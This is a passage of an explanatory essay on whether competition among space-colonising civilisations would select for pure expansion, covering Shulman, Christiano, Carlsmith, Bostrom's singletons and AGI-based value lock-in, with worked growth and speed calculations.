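Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations. One wants to fill the stars with happy people, and the other, which he called the Locusts, only wants to expand. The first can also expand as fast as possible and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Until then, it only has to carry extra instructions for what to do later. A probe might carry an exabyte of data for navigation and construction. A gigabyte would hold very long instructions and add only a billionth to that data. Since data would make up little of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that the probe might be slower by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

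The happier civilisation would also burn resources for speed at first, because the stars it gained would be worth more to it than the fuel. But this would become less worthwhile as empty stars ran out, and the last colonists to arrive would have no reason to do it. If the reachable region were a uniform ball, the outermost tenth of its radius would contain 27% of its volume. Hanson accepted that this strategy could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

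In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano generalises the argument. He argues that an agent with any goal for the distant future has reason to survive and acquire resources now, and concludes that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. For example, an investor who spends nothing ends up richer than one who spends, whatever each wants the money for.

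He gives two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals mostly act on evolved drives instead of planning far ahead, and people cannot pass on their values accurately. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. Machines that planned far ahead and copied their objectives exactly would have neither limitation.

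Christiano also expects the long-term preferences that survive to resemble people's moral views, because selfish preferences mostly concern the near future. This last step is the weakest, because selection for patience favors a patient tyrant as much as a patient altruist. If both expand equally well, each keeps roughly the share it started with, so the result depends on who was patient at the beginning. Christiano acknowledges that he drew his impressions of people's long-term values mainly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

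A patient agent must also decide when to stop waiting. If waiting always brings more resources, an agent that wants as many happy people as possible will never create any, and will behave exactly like a Locust for ever. Shulman's strategy therefore works only if growth ends.

### What slower growth costs

A lineage that grows slightly more slowly than its rivals can still end up with a large share, as long as the growth phase isn't too long. Suppose the faster lineage doubles $D$ times while the other grows at a rate lower by a fraction $c$. The slower lineage then doubles only $(1-c)D$ times. If they began at the same size, the ratio of slower to faster is

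$$2^{-cD}$$

One hundred doublings multiply a lineage by about $10^{30}$, so the descendants of a one-kilogram machine would together have more than half the mass of the Sun. The table shows how different penalties affect a lineage over that much growth.

| Reduction in growth rate | Doublings completed | Size relative to the faster lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 93% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 5% | 95 | 3% |
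| 10% | 90 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50 | about $10^{-15}$ |

A lineage that spends a tenth of its surplus on art and reinvests the rest would be about a thousandth the size of a rival that reinvests everything. It would still have about 200 times the mass of the Earth, so competition would not have removed its objective unless the rival attacked it. The lineage could make up for the 10% penalty by starting 1,024 times as large as the rival. Selection therefore needs either large penalties or many doublings to overcome early advantages.

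### How growth ends

Exponential growth cannot continue for long once a civilisation has used the matter around its own star. In $t$ years it can spread no farther than $t$ light-years, so the volume it occupies grows at most as the cube of time. Each doubling of that volume takes at least 26% of the time that has passed, or 260 years after the first thousand years and 260,000 years after the first million. The expansion of the universe sets a final limit, because galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away are already out of reach even at the speed of light.

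A race across space punishes small differences more severely than growth at home does. Suppose two lineages start a distance $d$ apart and one travels more slowly by a fraction $\varepsilon$. In the direction directly away from its rival, the slower lineage has a head start of $d$. The rival catches up when the slower one has travelled

$$r = d\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If the slower lineage has a head start of 10 light-years and a 1% speed penalty, the faster lineage overtakes it after 990 light-years and gets everything beyond. With Shulman's penalty of one part in a trillion, that would take 10 trillion light-years, hundreds of times farther than anyone can go. The slower lineage stays ahead all the way to the limit only if its penalty is below about one part in 1.6 billion. This calculation ignores the expansion of space, but it shows how much Shulman's reply depends on a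 tiny penalty. Instructions to be carried out later could have a penalty that small, but almost no activity along the way could.

Selection also has far less opportunity to act when there are few generations, as *Space races* points out. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to the stars of its galaxy. Colonisation would take only a few generations, whereas crossing 10 billion light-years in hops of 1,000 light-years would take 10 million generations. But *Space races* adds that this long-range plan does not aim for the greatest speed, so competition within a civilisation might lead to a different strategy.

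Once every star has an owner, a lineage can grow only by taking resources from others. Patient agents must then defend their resources while finally spending them on what they want. Suppose that one unit of resources spent on defence stops $k$ units spent on attack. If an equally large neighbour spends everything on attack, a lineage must spend $1/k$ of its resources on defence. If $k$ is 10, it keeps 90% for other purposes, or 70% if three such neighbours attack together. If $k$ is 1, defending against even one such neighbour leaves nothing for other purposes.

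Nobody knows what $k$ would be in a war between stars. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that such wars would favour the defender, but he is not so sure. One commenter on the talk guessed, with no measurement to support the figure, that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter also thought serious precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be hard.

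### Objectives that cannot wait

The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from an essay by Christiano, is the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. It works for objectives that an agent can postpone. For example, someone who wants to make happy people can spend a million years building spaceships first. An agent cannot postpone objectives that concern the present or the means it may use.

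Present consumption is the simplest case. People who want to enjoy their own lives must consume some resources while they are alive. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on whether they want a fixed amount or a share of everything. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation using the rest could leave that light to humans while giving up almost nothing. If people wanted to consume half of all output, however, they would be in the last row of the table. Even a fixed amount is a large disadvantage early on, when industry has little beyond the Earth to use.

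Carlsmith notes that a civilisation that protects humans also has a weakness its rivals lack. An enemy could threaten the humans to gain concessions, so the civilisation may have to give up much more than the sunlight the humans use.

The competitive disadvantage of restraint towards others is harder to estimate. Carlsmith mentions agents that refuse to lie, cheat or steal on principle. Such agents lose opportunities, but others may trade with them more readily because they keep their word. That advantage depends on reciprocity, which may be hard to maintain between colonies thousands of light-years apart. If the most efficient way to run a colony causes suffering, a lineage that wants to prevent suffering cannot use that method for a million years and then stop, because the suffering would already have happened.

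If a pacifist lineage, one that refuses to fight, has a 1% chance per century of meeting an attacker that destroys it, its chance of surviving is 37% over 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 over 100,000 years. A willingness to fight in self-defence removes much of this risk, so competition would select far more strongly against pacifism than against peacefulness that allows self-defence.

Carlsmith adds that rivals may do better if they care less about what their descendants want, since they can skip the work of checking. Agents that don't stop to think may also have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Checking takes little work where it means comparing two files, but more where descendants learn and someone has to judge whether their objectives have changed.

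Even if competition removed every objective except expansion, the result might not be as empty as Bostrom's first future. Carlsmith points out that Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. They might also be conscious, if every mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. He thinks kindness to the weak is less likely to survive, because it brings no obvious advantage. He opposes unlimited competition because he takes the possibility of a very bad outcome seriously.

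### Agreements and singletons

Agreements can prevent some of these losses. If two civilisations both want resources for later use, they would do better to divide the stars in advance than to burn half the resources in a race, provided that each could verify the other's compliance. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements. But they fail with Locusts, which do not regard the burning as a loss. Someone would have to prevent Locusts from arising or keep them too weak to matter.

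Hanson (2008) likewise argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of colonists' "personalities" will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, coordination seldom extends beyond a body or a group.

Bostrom proposes coordinating everyone as a solution. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve.

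A singleton could stop selection from removing valued activities by forbidding anyone to create replicators that only expand, or by changing which types grow fastest. If one lineage spends a tenth of its surplus on art and another reinvests everything, taxing the second a tenth of its surplus would make them grow at the same rate. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that if the fittest types would otherwise be ones that nobody values, only a singleton could prevent them from taking over.

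A singleton would suppress competition among its parts, as bodies and bee colonies do. But their methods evolved because bodies and colonies with better methods left more offspring. A singleton has no competitors, so none would replace it if its rules were bad. It would also be vulnerable to internal selection, because officials or programs that were good at gaining influence could become more common in its government, whatever its original purpose.

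Carlsmith compares the suppression of rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. He worries about totalitarian rule, stagnation and an end to experimentation, and warns that people who call for more control seldom get the kind they wanted. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition.

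A ban limited to replicators whose only objective is to expand seems easier to justify than general control, because it would leave people free to pursue nearly everything else. But enforcing even this ban would require inspecting everyone able to build a replicator, and the inspectors could use the same powers for other purposes.

### Preserving values for millions of years

No human government has lasted long enough to control evolution over cosmic periods. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and later generations reinterpret the laws. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could preserve detailed values and pursue them competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

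The argument starts from the claim that a digital institution could store a whole AI system that understands what its constitution means, whereas a written constitution needs someone to interpret it. The institution could prevent accidental changes by comparing and repairing copies, as a self-replicating machine could do with its description, and could protect the copies from disasters by storing them in many places. Suppose there are 20 archives, each with a 10% chance of destruction per century, and the survivors rebuild any that are lost. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all 20 in the same century is $10^{-20}$, or about $10^{-16}$ over a million years.

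Preserving a file is much easier than running a government that continues to follow it. If an AI's objectives sat in a separate part of its program, engineers could leave that part unchanged while the rest learned. Nobody knows how to separate objectives this way in present neural networks, so new learning could alter them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests reloading the original AI from time to time to check its successors. It compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. Forethought also notes that death has always limited how long particular rulers and values last, and that digital minds would not have to die.

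Madison's ghost would need to learn about computers before he could rule on computer surveillance, and learning about them might change his mind about other things. The original AI would face the same difficulty with technologies invented after its makers stored it. Teaching several fresh copies separately and comparing their verdicts would help detect accidental changes but, as with von Neumann's voting machines, would not reveal a flaw that all the copies shared.

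Undetected changes could accumulate over the periods that Finnveden and colleagues discuss. Suppose the institution revises itself every 1,000 years and each revision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering its objectives without anyone noticing. Over a million years, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding this. To have the same chance over a trillion years, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 10 billion per revision. It could revise itself less often once technology stopped advancing, but it would be less able to deal with anything new. Selection adds to the danger, because a colony whose objectives had shifted towards expansion would spread, while most other changes would give no advantage.

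*Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay in a series on the long-term effects of AI, identifies lock-in as one of the weakest points in the series' argument. Finnveden and colleagues argue more convincingly that information could be preserved than that control could be kept, because control also depends on what rivals do. They argue only that AGI would make such stability feasible, not that anyone would choose it. The method would also preserve a dictator's wishes just as effectively as a constitution.

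### Distance and rivals

A singleton spread over many stars could not be governed from one capital, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Each colony would need its own copy of the institution and the means to enforce its rules. If the copies stayed accurate, colonies could cooperate without communicating, but only if each copy's objectives concerned more than its own survival.

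An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading through space could raise the chance of human extinction, because separated populations would grow apart with no common authority to keep peace between them. This is a serious objection if colonists are biological or free to redesign themselves. It is weaker against colonies that preserve the same objectives and check one another's compliance, but only a reliable system of preservation could produce such colonies.

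Rivals could also leave before a singleton formed. If a group left at 99% of the speed of light and a pursuer followed ten years later at 99.9%, the pursuer would need 1,100 years to catch up. By then the group could have founded colonies at many stars. If both travelled at the same speed, the pursuer would never catch up.

Another civilisation might have started on a different planet. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that had limited its own competition would probably lose to fully grown alien Locusts, or waste much of its wealth on an arms race with them. He guesses, though, that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. If he is right, the main rivals would come from Earth, and a singleton could exclude them only if it controlled launches before anyone else could send a self-replicating probe.
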